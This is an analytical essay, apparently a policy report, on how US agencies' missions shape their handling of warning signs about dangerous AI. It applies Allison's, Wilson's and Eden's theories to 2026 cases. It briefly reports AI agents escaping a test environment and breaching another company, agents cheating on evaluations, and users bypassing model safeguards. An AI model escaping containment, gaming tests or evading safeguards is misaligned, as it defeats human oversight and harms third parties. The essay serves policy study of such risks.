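# How government agencies' missions shape their response to warning signs of dangerous AI

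## Warning signs of dangerous AI and the agencies that receive them

In the United States, no single regulator collects evidence that an AI system may be dangerous. AI companies take some of it to the Commerce Department and some to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications. The military learns other things from using the models, and several White House offices hear about all this second-hand. These bodies have different jobs and can view the same company or model differently. In 2026 the Pentagon treated the AI developer Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while the White House was working closely with it. The CNN reporter Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, called this "a confusing double standard". Most of the documented disputes and most of the evidence about them are American, with Britain and the European Union serving as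 comparisons.

### Four kinds of warning sign

A warning sign is any evidence that an AI system may be dangerous, even if the evidence falls short of proof and no one has been harmed.

One kind of warning sign is a capability test result, which measures what a model can do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A result like this does not show whether anyone outside the company could get the model to do the same.

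Safeguards limit what users can do with a model, and a safeguard failure is a way around them. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, over concerns that users could get past the models' safeguards. The severity of such a failure depends on the model's capabilities, so a bypass on a weak model is only a nuisance.

An incident is an event that has already happened in the world. In July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that a system of several AI agents had escaped its test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, because of luck or because the last control worked. For example, an agent might find a working route out of its test environment, but a monitor shuts it down before it reaches an outside machine. Near misses are probably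 the easiest warning signs to lose, since nobody outside the company sees them unless the company reports them.

American officials draw these lines in different places. (Their recent documents use "SI" for "AI". President Trump ordered the executive branch to adopt the term "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine reported in *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.) In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition does not require harm, so the near miss just described could well count. The word "uninstructed" excludes anything that the operator or an attacker told the agent to do, so a criminal who persuades a model to ignore its guardrails has not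 caused a control incident.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) has a wider scope, covering attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), written for the military and the intelligence agencies, instead defines incident response as dealing with degraded performance, lost data or leaked data, including from malfunctions and hostile attacks. That definition suits a user worried about losing a tool, but it fits the July breach poorly, because the system worked too well and the damage fell on someone other than its user.

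### Warning shots

A warning shot is an incident that falls short of a catastrophe but is alarming enough that it could change policy. The July breach is the obvious candidate. Gold called it a watershed for the industry, and some people compared it to the velociraptors' escape in *Jurassic Park*.

Evidence can move a government to act without being a warning shot in this sense. Late in 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA of much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken any encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This finding worried the agency and was enough for the administration to ask the companies to pause the work, though no incident had occurred.

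### Signal and noise

Warning signs usually arrive mixed with other information. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised a government whose codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. She borrowed the terms "signal" and "noise" from communications engineering. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is the information arriving with it that is irrelevant or points elsewhere.

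In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of Pearl Harbor. American analysts had decoded the message by October. In hindsight it looks like preparation for an air raid, but at the time it was one of many Japanese requests for shipping news from various ports, and other signs pointed to an attack on Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had relevant evidence but also too much irrelevant information, and that the signals looked clear only after the attack. Secrecy made the problem worse because few people saw the decoded messages, and the commanders in Hawaii were not among them.

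Evidence about AI has its own noise. AI agents can cheat on evaluations, as Commerce's testing centre has discussed on its research blog, and a score obtained by cheating does not show the ability being tested. Companies add to the noise because they gain from describing their models as powerful and from playing down any bypass. Anthropic responded to the June order by saying that the government had overreacted and had no technical facts to support the order. In Wohlstetter's terms, the two sides disagreed about whether the bypass was a signal.

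Hindsight is a problem here as well, because the test results that pointed to the July breach are easy to pick out now that it has happened. It is fairer to the officials, though harder, to ask what else they were reading in the same weeks.

### Who receives the evidence

An agency's mandate is what law or a presidential order requires of it. Its mission is the task its own staff regard as central, which may differ from its mandate. Mandates are easier to identify, and two presidential documents from June 2026 contain many of those concerning AI. NSPM-11 covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers computer security and the testing of new models.

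Under the executive order, the NSA Director decides, after consulting others, which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order creates no authority for compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that this leaves a gap because a major developer can decline to take part.

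The Commerce Department's AI testing centre was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn, when it became CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current mandate. The table's evidence column is an inference from each body's tasks and from known cases, because no official document lists which agency learns of which warning signs first.

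| Body (and head, late 2026) | Mandate concerning AI | Evidence it probably sees first | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, also called the Department of War (Pete Hegseth) | Speed up military use of AI; defend its own networks; update its directive on autonomous weapons | How models behave in military use, and which uses a supplier refuses | An end to contracts with companies that repeatedly act against NSPM-11's policies; a supply-chain risk designation, which Anthropic has fought in court |
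| NSA, part of the Pentagon (deputy director Tim Kosiba) | Run classified tests of models' cyber capabilities; help companies secure their AI | Results of those tests; companies' findings about encryption | Designation of a covered frontier model, but no ban on its release under the June order |
| Director of National Intelligence (Jay Clayton) | Oversee the intelligence agencies; collect intelligence on foreign AI; lead the new Super Intelligence Force | Foreign models and foreign governments' plans for them | Intelligence priorities; an end to contracts for intelligence systems, on the same terms as the Pentagon |
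| Commerce (Howard Lutnick): Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Control exports of technology with military uses | Licence applications; reports of foreign access to controlled technology | A binding stop on unlicensed exports |
| Commerce: National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST; Arvind Raman) | Develop measurement methods, guidelines and voluntary standards | What companies and researchers report at workshops and in consultations | Nothing; companies choose whether to follow its standards |
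| Commerce: CAISSI, inside NIST (Raman, acting) | Be industry's main contact; lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; assess foreign models | Tests of models that companies hand over before release | Nothing; companies take part by agreement |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in Homeland Security | Defend civilian federal networks; help states and operators of infrastructure | Break-ins and software flaws in those networks | Binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but not to AI companies |
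| Treasury (Scott Bessent) | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws; share the lead on the voluntary framework for early access to models | Flaws that AI tools find in widely used software | Nothing under the June order; the clearinghouse relies on voluntary collaboration |
| Energy Department's laboratories | Apply AI to national-security science; help to evaluate models | What models know about nuclear weapons | Nothing beyond the department's own systems and contracts |
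| National Cyber Director (Sean Cairncross) | Coordinate cyber policy from the White House; advise the NSA Director on designations | Other agencies' reports | Little directly |
| White House science office (Michael Kratsios) | Advise the President on technology; advise on designations; review testing methods | Other agencies' reports | Little directly |

Export control is the only power in the table that took a commercial model off the market in 2026. It belongs to a bureau whose purpose is not to test models, while the bodies with a mandate to test them have no formal power to stop them.

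Practice may differ from the formal rules. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei gives no names or dates for these cases. If the article is right, the table considerably understates the NSA's power.

CAISI's position is also unsettled. It has testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. But it has about 30 staff and no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year and reported that its officials had begun answering informally to a White House office, part of a longer dispute over who should test models.

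Two foreign bodies do comparable work:

- The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models with about three times CAISSI's staff and eight times its budget, and cannot block a release.
- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, a law that lets the Commission demand information, restrict a model's sale and fine its provider.

### Reading the evidence and choosing a response

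An agency's mission may shape how its officials interpret a warning sign, what they do about it, or both. Suppose a test shows that an ordinary user can get working attack code out of a model. Officials at Commerce and at the NSA might both call this serious, but one side might propose an export ban while the other asks the company for a quiet delay. Mission would then have affected only the response. Or one side might call it serious while the other points out that similar code is already easy to find, in which case they would disagree about the evidence itself. The two effects can be hard to separate in practice, because an official with only one tool may come to describe the problem as the kind that tool fixes.

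Agencies may respond differently to a warning sign for reasons other than mission. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations while the NSA's benchmarks are classified, so the two may have seen different evidence. Agencies that agree may also act differently because only one has the legal power to act. The best test of mission's effect would be a case in which two agencies had the same evidence and similar powers, but there are few such cases.

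### Timeline of 2026

- **Early 2026:** Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- **April:** Anthropic announces Mythos and withholds it from the public.
- **April:** CAISI tests the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NIST.
- **April:** CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, leaves after four days.
- **5 May:** CAISI announces its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and deletes the notice days later at the White House's request.
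- **2 June:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **5 June:** Trump issues NSPM-11.
- **June:** The Commerce Department's export-control order forces Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable.
- **25 June:** A House committee advances a bill to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).
- **July:** OpenAI discloses the breach of Hugging Face.
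- **21 July:** Bennet, in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), reports that Burns's successor has resigned and that Raman will act as head.
- **27 August:** DiMolfetta, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), reports on the NSA's key role in the voluntary testing programme.
- **29 September:** Trump hosts AI executives and issues the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).
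- **4 October:** Trump names Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).
- **12 October:** Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relays a report that three CAISSI officials will answer to Kratsios and Cairncross.
- **16 October:** NIST, the NSA and CISA publish ten voluntary practices for handling incidents.
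- **8 November:** ABC News reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research.
- **Early December:** The NSA issues a public warning about AI and encryption.
- **5 December:** OpenAI and Anthropic announce that their researchers have found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.
- **6 December:** VandeHei reports on the NSA's unpublicised reviews of unreleased models.

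## Three models of how governments act

The best-known theory of why agencies respond differently to the same evidence comes from a study of the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison explained the blockade three times, each time with a different model of how a government works. He expanded the article into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971, and he and Philip Zelikow revised it in 1999 using Kennedy's secret recordings of the crisis meetings.

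### The rational actor model

In this model a government is a single decision-maker with one set of goals. It lists its options, estimates what would follow from each and picks the one that serves its goals best. Analysts usually start from an action and look for the goal that would make it sensible. Allison's example is how Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two specialists on the Soviet Union at the RAND Corporation, explained why the Soviets sent missiles to Cuba. A few medium-range missiles would have been enough to defend Cuba, but the Soviets also sent longer-range ones that cost more and were easier to spot. Horelick and Rush concluded that the main aim was to overcome the American lead in nuclear weapons.

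Much of the model's appeal is that analysts can use it with little inside information. It also predicts that a government is less likely to choose an option when that option's drawbacks increase. Allison objected that an imaginative analyst can find a goal that makes almost any action look rational, so finding one may not explain why the government acted.

### The organizational process model

In this model, a government is a loose alliance of large organizations, and most of what it does comes from routines that existed before the problem arose. Leaders choose which routines to start and can disturb the organizations' behaviour, but they have little control over the details.

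The model starts from the fact that governments divide up problems. No president can follow every foreign threat, so each organization gets part of the work and some discretion over how to do it. People working on different parts may then see different things. In September 1962, shipping analysts noticed that two Soviet lumber ships had arrived in Cuba riding high in the water, which meant their cargo was bulky but light. The analysts recorded this carefully, but specialists who knew that the Soviet Union was short of ships saw nothing odd in its use of lumber carriers.

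A standard procedure is a routine that an agency has ready for a class of situations. Agencies need routines because hundreds of people have to act together. On average, routines work better than improvisation, but an unusual case may get a slow or unsuitable response, and critical cases are often unusual. For example, Cuban refugees reported countless missile sightings in 1962, and many of their reports were inaccurate. One report described Castro's pilot boasting, after a night of drinking, that Cuba had atomic weapons. Staff spent two weeks on initial checks before sending reports to Washington.

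Staff with a narrow responsibility also develop parochial priorities. Recruitment, long service, rewards and pressure from colleagues strengthen these priorities, as do outside clients such as interest groups. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, developed this point in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). He used "organizational essence" to mean the dominant group's view of what an organization's missions and capabilities should be. For the Air Force of the 1950s, the essence was flying combat aircraft, above all bombers, and its leaders were slow to embrace long-range missiles. Halperin expected officials to fight hardest for tasks within the essence and often to be indifferent to other tasks. Essence is close to mission, though a rival group inside the agency may reject it. An organizational frame, by contrast, shapes how staff define a problem.

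When no procedure fits, staff look for a new response close to the symptom and close to what they already do. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers wanted to know whether aircraft could destroy the missiles without doing much other damage. Air Force planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba. American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", so the planners assumed that extensive bombing was necessary. A closer look in the second week showed that moving the missiles took six days. The small strike then became a real option, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade.

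Allison's rule of thumb was that an organization will behave only slightly differently tomorrow from how it behaves today. Sharp changes happen mostly after obvious failures or long budget cuts, and Allison admitted that the model was weak at predicting them.

### The bureaucratic politics model

The bureaucratic politics model focuses on individual officials, whom Allison called players, rather than organizations. Each player holds a job that brings certain duties and advantages. Their stakes include the national interest as they see it, their agency's programmes, and their own reputation. Their power comes from formal authority, expertise and allies, and from skill in using them. No player has enough power to settle an important issue alone, so they bargain, and the outcome may be one that none of them wanted.

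Officials bargain through action channels, the regular routes for dealing with a type of issue. A channel determines who takes part, when they enter and whose staff carry out the decision. For instance, weapons purchases go through the annual budget, while a crisis goes to a small group around the president. An official outside the channel may have no say in the decision, even with the best evidence.

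Bargaining also affects how officials present uncertain evidence. An official who thinks the evidence favors acting by only 51 to 49 has a reason to argue as if the case were overwhelming, because colleagues who sound sure tend to win out over those who hesitate. Officials may therefore sound more certain in meetings than they are.

The model's most famous proposition is "where you stand depends on where you sit". Allison credited it, with some doubt, to the political scientist Don K. Price, but many people know it as Miles's law, after the American civil servant Rufus Miles. In the late 1940s Miles supervised budget examiners, one of whom harshly criticized the agency whose spending he reviewed. The agency offered the examiner a job, and Miles correctly predicted that he would soon be defending it.

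Allison's example is a dispute over the B-36 bomber. An admiral called it a bad gamble with national security, while the Air Force Secretary praised its ability to destroy distant targets. Allison thought that officials' jobs very reliably predicted their positions in budget and equipment disputes like this one. On other issues, he allowed for more influence from personality and past commitments. Researchers have since tested the law statistically.

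### The U-2 flights over Cuba

The United States might have found the missiles about three weeks earlier than it did. On 29 August a U-2 photographed sites for anti-aircraft missiles, of the type that had brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. A photograph from that day in the National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery* shows no construction at San Cristóbal in western Cuba, where nuclear missiles later appeared. According to *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland 2005), which used newly declassified records, recognizable missile equipment reached the area on 17 or 18 September, but no U-2 photographed it until 14 October.

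A rational actor explanation would compare the value of the photographs with the risk of losing a plane. The anti-aircraft missiles raised that risk, which the CIA put at one in six by October. On 19 September the intelligence chiefs judged that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba, so further photographs seemed less valuable. New reports then pointed to San Cristóbal, which made photographs more valuable, and Kennedy approved a flight. This account explains the direction of policy, but it is weaker at explaining why ten days passed between 4 October, when officials took up the question of western Cuba, and the flight on the 14th.

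Allison explained those ten days mainly by organizational process. In his account, an interagency reconnaissance committee decided on 4 October to send a U-2 over western Cuba. Pentagon officials wanted a uniformed pilot in case the plane went down, and claimed the mission for the Air Force. The CIA replied that this was intelligence work and that its own U-2s were better at avoiding anti-aircraft missiles. They argued for five days while the State Department pressed for safer alternatives such as drones. The Air Force won, and its pilots then had to learn to fly the CIA's planes. Allison thought such a delay was nearly inevitable, because many jobs straddle jurisdictions and "vigorous organizations are imperialistic".

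Allison used bureaucratic politics to explain the lack of flights in September. Elections were near, and Kennedy had publicly denied that there were offensive missiles in Cuba. John McCone, the CIA director, suspected that they were coming, but Kennedy attributed this to McCone's hawkish views. McCone then left for his honeymoon on the Riviera and sent warnings by telegram. His deputy, Marshall Carter, knew that the president had received McCone's view coolly and hesitated to circulate the warnings outside the CIA. On 10 September, just after a U-2 was lost over China, the reconnaissance committee chose to avoid western Cuba. Losing another plane would have embarrassed Kennedy, who had just played down the danger.

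The declassified records change several parts of this story. Holland showed that the restrictions of 10 September came from a meeting in the White House office of McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. Bundy had cancelled the remaining September flight that afternoon. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, feared an international incident and proposed four short flights instead, two outside Cuban airspace and two over small parts of central and eastern Cuba. The committee's experts were present, but the men redrawing the routes far outranked them.

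The CIA's routine was to cancel any U-2 flight if the forecast showed more than 25 per cent cloud. This made the restrictions much worse because it was hurricane season. Kennedy also insisted that the CIA finish its approved flights before asking for new ones. The last two of the four approved flights took place on 5 and 7 October and found no offensive missiles.

No one ordered a flight over San Cristóbal on 4 October either. McCone protested that day to the group overseeing covert operations against Cuba, and its members argued about whether any restrictions on flights existed. Nobody had written any down, but the CIA had stopped proposing flights it expected the White House to refuse. The group asked for a study of alternatives to the U-2, which took until 9 October. Kennedy approved a single flight that day, but bad weather and the Air Force pilot's training delayed it another five days.

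The dispute over pilots, Allison's main evidence for the organizational process model, therefore probably explains only part of the second five days. Bureaucratic politics seems to explain how the gap began, though Rusk's caution was also a considered judgement about risks. But no one at the meeting on 10 September chose to leave western Cuba unwatched for five weeks. The cloud rule contributed a lot to the length of the gap, so the organizational process model still helps explain it, with the cloud rule as the main evidence instead of the dispute over pilots.

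The agency credited with a piece of evidence is not always the one that found it. Allison reported that a colonel at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency suspected San Cristóbal by late September. Holland also revised this account, finding that CIA officers had marked the area on a map and asked the colonel to request the flight, because they feared that the White House would discount a request from the CIA.

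### Objections and replies

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, disputed the view that presidents are trapped by the permanent bureaucracy. He argued that presidents choose senior officials, decide whose advice to hear and can overrule an agency when they care enough. He also worried that blaming the bureaucracy would let elected leaders escape responsibility for their choices. The U-2 case partly supports him, since two of Kennedy's appointees overturned an established flight schedule in an afternoon. However, Kennedy had also appointed McCone, whom he distrusted. Kennedy probably gave little thought to how the cloud rule would affect the new schedule, and the power to intervene is less useful to a president who does not know which routine matters.

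Robert Art, in *Bureaucratic Politics and American Foreign Policy* (1973), doubted that jobs shape the views of senior officials as much as the model suggests. He gave more weight to domestic politics and to assumptions shared by a whole generation of policymakers. Allison had allowed for something like this when he wrote that officials bring "baggage" to their positions. But baggage can explain any official who departs from the agency line, so no case would count against the model. Miles's law is therefore testable only if someone states the expected position before the official speaks.

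David Welch, in *The Organizational Process and Bureaucratic Politics Paradigms* (1992), checked the models against historical evidence, including evidence from the missile crisis, and found weak support. Leaders could often override routines, and officials' jobs were a poor guide to what they wanted. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, for example, at first argued that the missiles made little military difference and then backed the blockade, while the generals in his own department wanted to attack. One reply is that the crisis was a hard test for these models. Allison picked it because a few people deciding under extreme threat should fit the rational actor model especially well. Routines and jobs may matter more when presidents pay less attention, as they will to most AI test results.

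In the most technical critique, *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), Bendor and Hammond found it hard to tell what each model assumes. Both the organizational process model and the bureaucratic politics model have many decision-makers with conflicting goals, limited information and imperfect reasoning, so an event that fits one will often fit the other.

They also thought that Allison had made the rational actor model too easy to refute, because his version leaves out uncertainty and the other side's reactions. An inspection game shows why both matter. Suppose that close inspection is worth 1 to the United States if there are missiles in Cuba and −1 if there are none, while casual inspection is worth −1 if there are missiles and 2 if there are none. If *q* is the probability that the Soviet Union installs missiles, close inspection is worth *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 on average, and casual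 inspection is worth −*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 3*q*. These are equal when *q* = 3/5. At any other value, the United States would have a clear best choice, and the Soviet Union could take advantage of it. The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose unpredictably. Patchy surveillance can therefore be rational, and doesn't prove that the government was disorganized.

Bendor and Hammond's other main objection was to Allison's assumption that simple routines produce simple, predictable behaviour. A simple rule can produce varied behaviour when its inputs vary, as the cloud rule did. Even without outside shocks, a fixed rule can give erratic results. One of their examples multiplies a number *x* by (1 − *x*) and then by 3.7, and feeds the answer back in. Starting from 0.4, it gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and 0.444, and never settles down. Large sets of rules can also make behaviour hard to predict.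 Someone who knows every legal precedent may still be unable to say which one a judge will apply.

Bendor and Hammond's argument is logical, and they did not claim that any particular agency behaves this way. Allison had also presented his propositions as tendencies that hold other things being equal. Still, under the stricter standard their objection sets, an analyst needs to say in advance which rule an agency's staff will apply. Finding afterwards that the agency followed one of its rules is weak evidence, because a large agency has a rule for most things.

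The 1999 edition renamed the second model "organizational behavior". Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition failed to explain the crisis and left some of the original conceptual problems unresolved.

### Three predictions for an alarming AI test

Suppose a government test shows that a new AI model can break into a power company's network without human help. The three models of government action lead to different expectations about what happens next.

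| Model | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | The response depends on the danger and on the costs of the options. Equally serious results get the same response, whichever agency receives them first. | The response varies with the receiving agency, although the danger, costs and available options are the same. |
| Organizational process | The agency handling the result first uses a procedure that it already had. Someone who knows its procedures can name the response in advance. | Staff quickly devise a new response to fit the case, or they apply a procedure that informed observers did not expect. |
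| Bureaucratic politics | Officials who have seen the same result recommend actions that use or enlarge their own agencies' powers. The final response depends on who is in the action channel. | Officials' jobs do not predict their recommendations, or the response stays the same when the participants change. |

To apply the rational actor prediction, an analyst needs to measure danger independently of the government's response. Otherwise, the analyst can call a result serious because the government acted, and then explain the action by the seriousness of the result. The analyst needs to be just as careful in measuring the downsides of a response. For example, an export ban does less harm if the model has few foreign users than if allied governments rely on it.

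The organizational process and bureaucratic politics predictions are harder to tell apart. If NSA officials propose classified testing and NIST officials propose new guidance, both models fit, because each group is recommending its usual work and defending its role. A change of personnel would help to separate them. If new officials respond to similar results as their predecessors did, routine is the better explanation. If they respond differently under the same written procedures, bargaining is more likely.

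## Mission: how an agency decides what kind of problem it sees

Before officials can choose a routine or start bargaining, they have to decide what kind of problem they face, and their agency's mission strongly influences that decision. A test showing that a model can hack might concern the people who buy military software, the people who break into foreign networks, or the people who repair domestic ones.

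### Mission, mandate and interest

In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) argued that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks, the work that its key staff must do well for the agency to succeed. When staff widely share and approve of that culture, the agency has a sense of mission.

An agency's mandate can be wider than its mission. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, has a mandate covering both accidents and disease, but Wilson noted that its staff found accidents easier to deal with. An inspector can see a missing guardrail and knows what a fall would do, but a chemical may cause cancer decades later, in a worker who has since changed jobs.

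An agency's mission also differs from its interest, meaning whatever brings it more money, staff or power. For years J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement, although the work would have brought the Bureau more agents, because he worried that drug money would corrupt them and ruin its reputation. His motives weren't selfless, but a theory that agencies always try to grow would wrongly predict that he'd take the work. John DiIulio, a former student of Wilson's, discussed such theories in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012). Wilson thought that officials with some freedom respond to their workload, their colleagues, their profession and sometimes their own convictions. He was willing to use rational choice theory to explain why career criminals break laws, but he didn't think it explained why most civil servants try to do their jobs of carrying out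 the law.

An agency's mission is distinct from the opinions of its current head. Kettl (2012), in *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, drew on Wilson's division of officials into operators, managers and executives, who can each have their own culture. Operators, who do the agency's main work, do the most to define its culture. A cabinet secretary is an executive who may leave within a few years. The secretary's views become part of the mission only if staff adopt them and keep them after the secretary leaves, so it is hard to tell those views from the mission in the middle of a term.

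A strong sense of mission helps staff cooperate without constant supervision, but they may neglect tasks outside that mission. An agency can also contain several cultures. Wilson gave the example of the NSA, whose staff both break and protect codes.

### Why nuclear planners left out fire

A mission can also limit what an agency's staff know. For more than half a century, American nuclear war planners calculated the damage from a bomb's blast but left out the damage from the fires it would start. Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) tries to explain why. The omission is strange because the Second World War had shown what fire could do to a city. In July 1943 an incendiary raid on Hamburg burned out more than five square miles in six hours.

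Fire also matters more as bombs get bigger. The distance at which a bomb produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its explosive power, while the distance at which it delivers a given amount of heat grows roughly with the square root, if the air is clear. A 300-kiloton bomb is 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, so its blast reaches about 2.7 times as far and its heat up to 4.5 times as far.

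Eden's explanation is an organizational frame. By her definition, a frame determines what counts as a problem, how staff represent it, which strategies they use and what limits they put on solutions (quoted in Hughes, 2006, *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*). The Air Force's doctrine was precision bombing, which meant destroying particular factories or bridges. Its officers needed to know how much force would wreck a given structure, so they recruited people who could work that out. These experts tested structures, rated types of building by how much blast they could withstand, and passed their methods on. No comparable group built up knowledge about fire. Planners could eventually say, truthfully, that they had good methods for blast and none for fire, which became another reason to leave fire out.

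The two sides also disagreed about how to model fire. Those who thought it was unpredictable imagined it spreading from building to building, so the result depended on countless local details. The physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues modelled a whole region burning at once. At that scale, many of the details stop mattering because the rising hot air pulls in strong winds from every side. Officials nearly adopted Brode's predictions for war planning but decided against it in 1992.

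Eden (2006), in *Response to My Critics*, described a military briefing that presented the nuclear war plan's results as percentages of targets destroyed. When someone in the audience asked how many people the plan would kill, the officer replied, "What we're talking about here is counter-military operations", and carried on.

Hughes also found a moral explanation persuasive, that planners may have found mass fire too horrible to think about or feared that the public would. Eden had looked for evidence of both and found none. The staff she studied showed no special sensitivity about fire and did not expect the public to see their calculations. Another critic, Hugh Gusterson, thought she had paid too little attention to presidents. She replied that presidential directives left the military much freedom over the details, but accepted that research on senior officers and White House policy might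 change her account.

Self-interest is not a good explanation either. A service that wanted more bombs had a reason to ignore fire damage, because counting it would have let planners cover the same targets with fewer bombs. But in the late 1940s the United States had very few bombs, so officers had good reason to count all the damage each one could do.

The most serious rival explanation is that fire really was too unpredictable, in which case the planners were being careful. Peter Zimmerman disputed Eden's physics in a hostile Physics Today review, *Whole World on Fire*. Eden (2005) answered in *Book Review on Fire* that Zimmerman had got her main example wrong, criticizing a 100-kiloton explosion on the ground when she had described a 300-kiloton one 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. She acknowledged that she had taken a side in an unfinished scientific dispute and had not studied British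 or Soviet planners, who would make a useful comparison. Still, the difficulty of predicting fire does not by itself explain why the government put so much more effort into understanding blast.

Agencies are still working out how to measure dangerous AI, so they may not have settled on how they define the problem. They could come to focus on a hacking test because it gives a clear score and leave out harms that are harder to score, much as US nuclear planners counted blast damage and left out fire damage.

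### Six definitions of one finding

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to about 40 organizations so they could repair their software before similar models became common. As a result, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox that month than in the previous 15 months combined (Bailey, 2026, *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*).

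Six agencies could accept this finding and still define it differently. The last two columns of the table are inferences from each agency's tasks.

| Agency | What the finding is | What its staff ask first | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon leadership | A weapon, and a dependency on a supplier | Can the company switch it off or restrict it? | Harm to people outside the military |
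| NSA | A tool for collecting intelligence, and an exposure | What can it break into, and who else has it? | Small organizations with no intelligence value |
| Commerce | A product and an export | Which foreigners can use it? | Misuse by Americans |
| NIST | A measurement task | Does the score reflect real ability? | How soon someone has to act |
| Treasury | A threat to banks | Could one attack spread through the financial system? | Hospitals and water companies |
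| CISA | A patching burden | Which flaws should operators fix first? | The model's value to American spies |

The Pentagon's definition of the problem is the best documented. In NSPM-11, the White House told the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" could disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. This treats a supplier's restrictions and an enemy's sabotage as versions of the same problem, the loss of a tool. The White House also told agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay", which makes that loss more serious.

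Officers at Cyber Command, the Pentagon's hacking force, also see AI models as a weapon. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Sabin (2026), in *Future of Cybersecurity*, about using models in both attack and defence. He said that the point of the military, at some scale, is "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous".

The published documents on the NSA mostly cover the security risks of AI. NSPM-11 asks the agency to help companies protect their models from theft and to write testing methods for the national security agencies. The use of AI to collect intelligence is an inference from the NSA's work. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) pointed out that intelligence operators could use models like Mythos to speed up their own hacking.

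In June, Commerce showed how it defined the problem when it barred foreign nationals from using the later models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. An export rule restricts access by nationality, so on paper an American criminal could keep access while an allied government's security team lost it.

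NIST's staff develop measurement methods, so they have to ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to, as in the testing centre's work on agents that cheat on evaluations. CISA's practical problem, by contrast, is getting flaws fixed. Since 2021 it has kept a list of flaws that attackers are already using and set deadlines for civilian agencies to fix them. Sabin described a "patching gap", because finding and exploiting a flaw is much easier than fixing it. A model that finds flaws faster will make CISA's list longer, unless it also helps people fix the flaws.

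All six definitions can be true at once, but they conflict when officials have to decide who gets the model. Treasury and CISA have reasons to give it to many defenders quickly, while an export control keeps it from some of those defenders.

### Who had access to Mythos Preview

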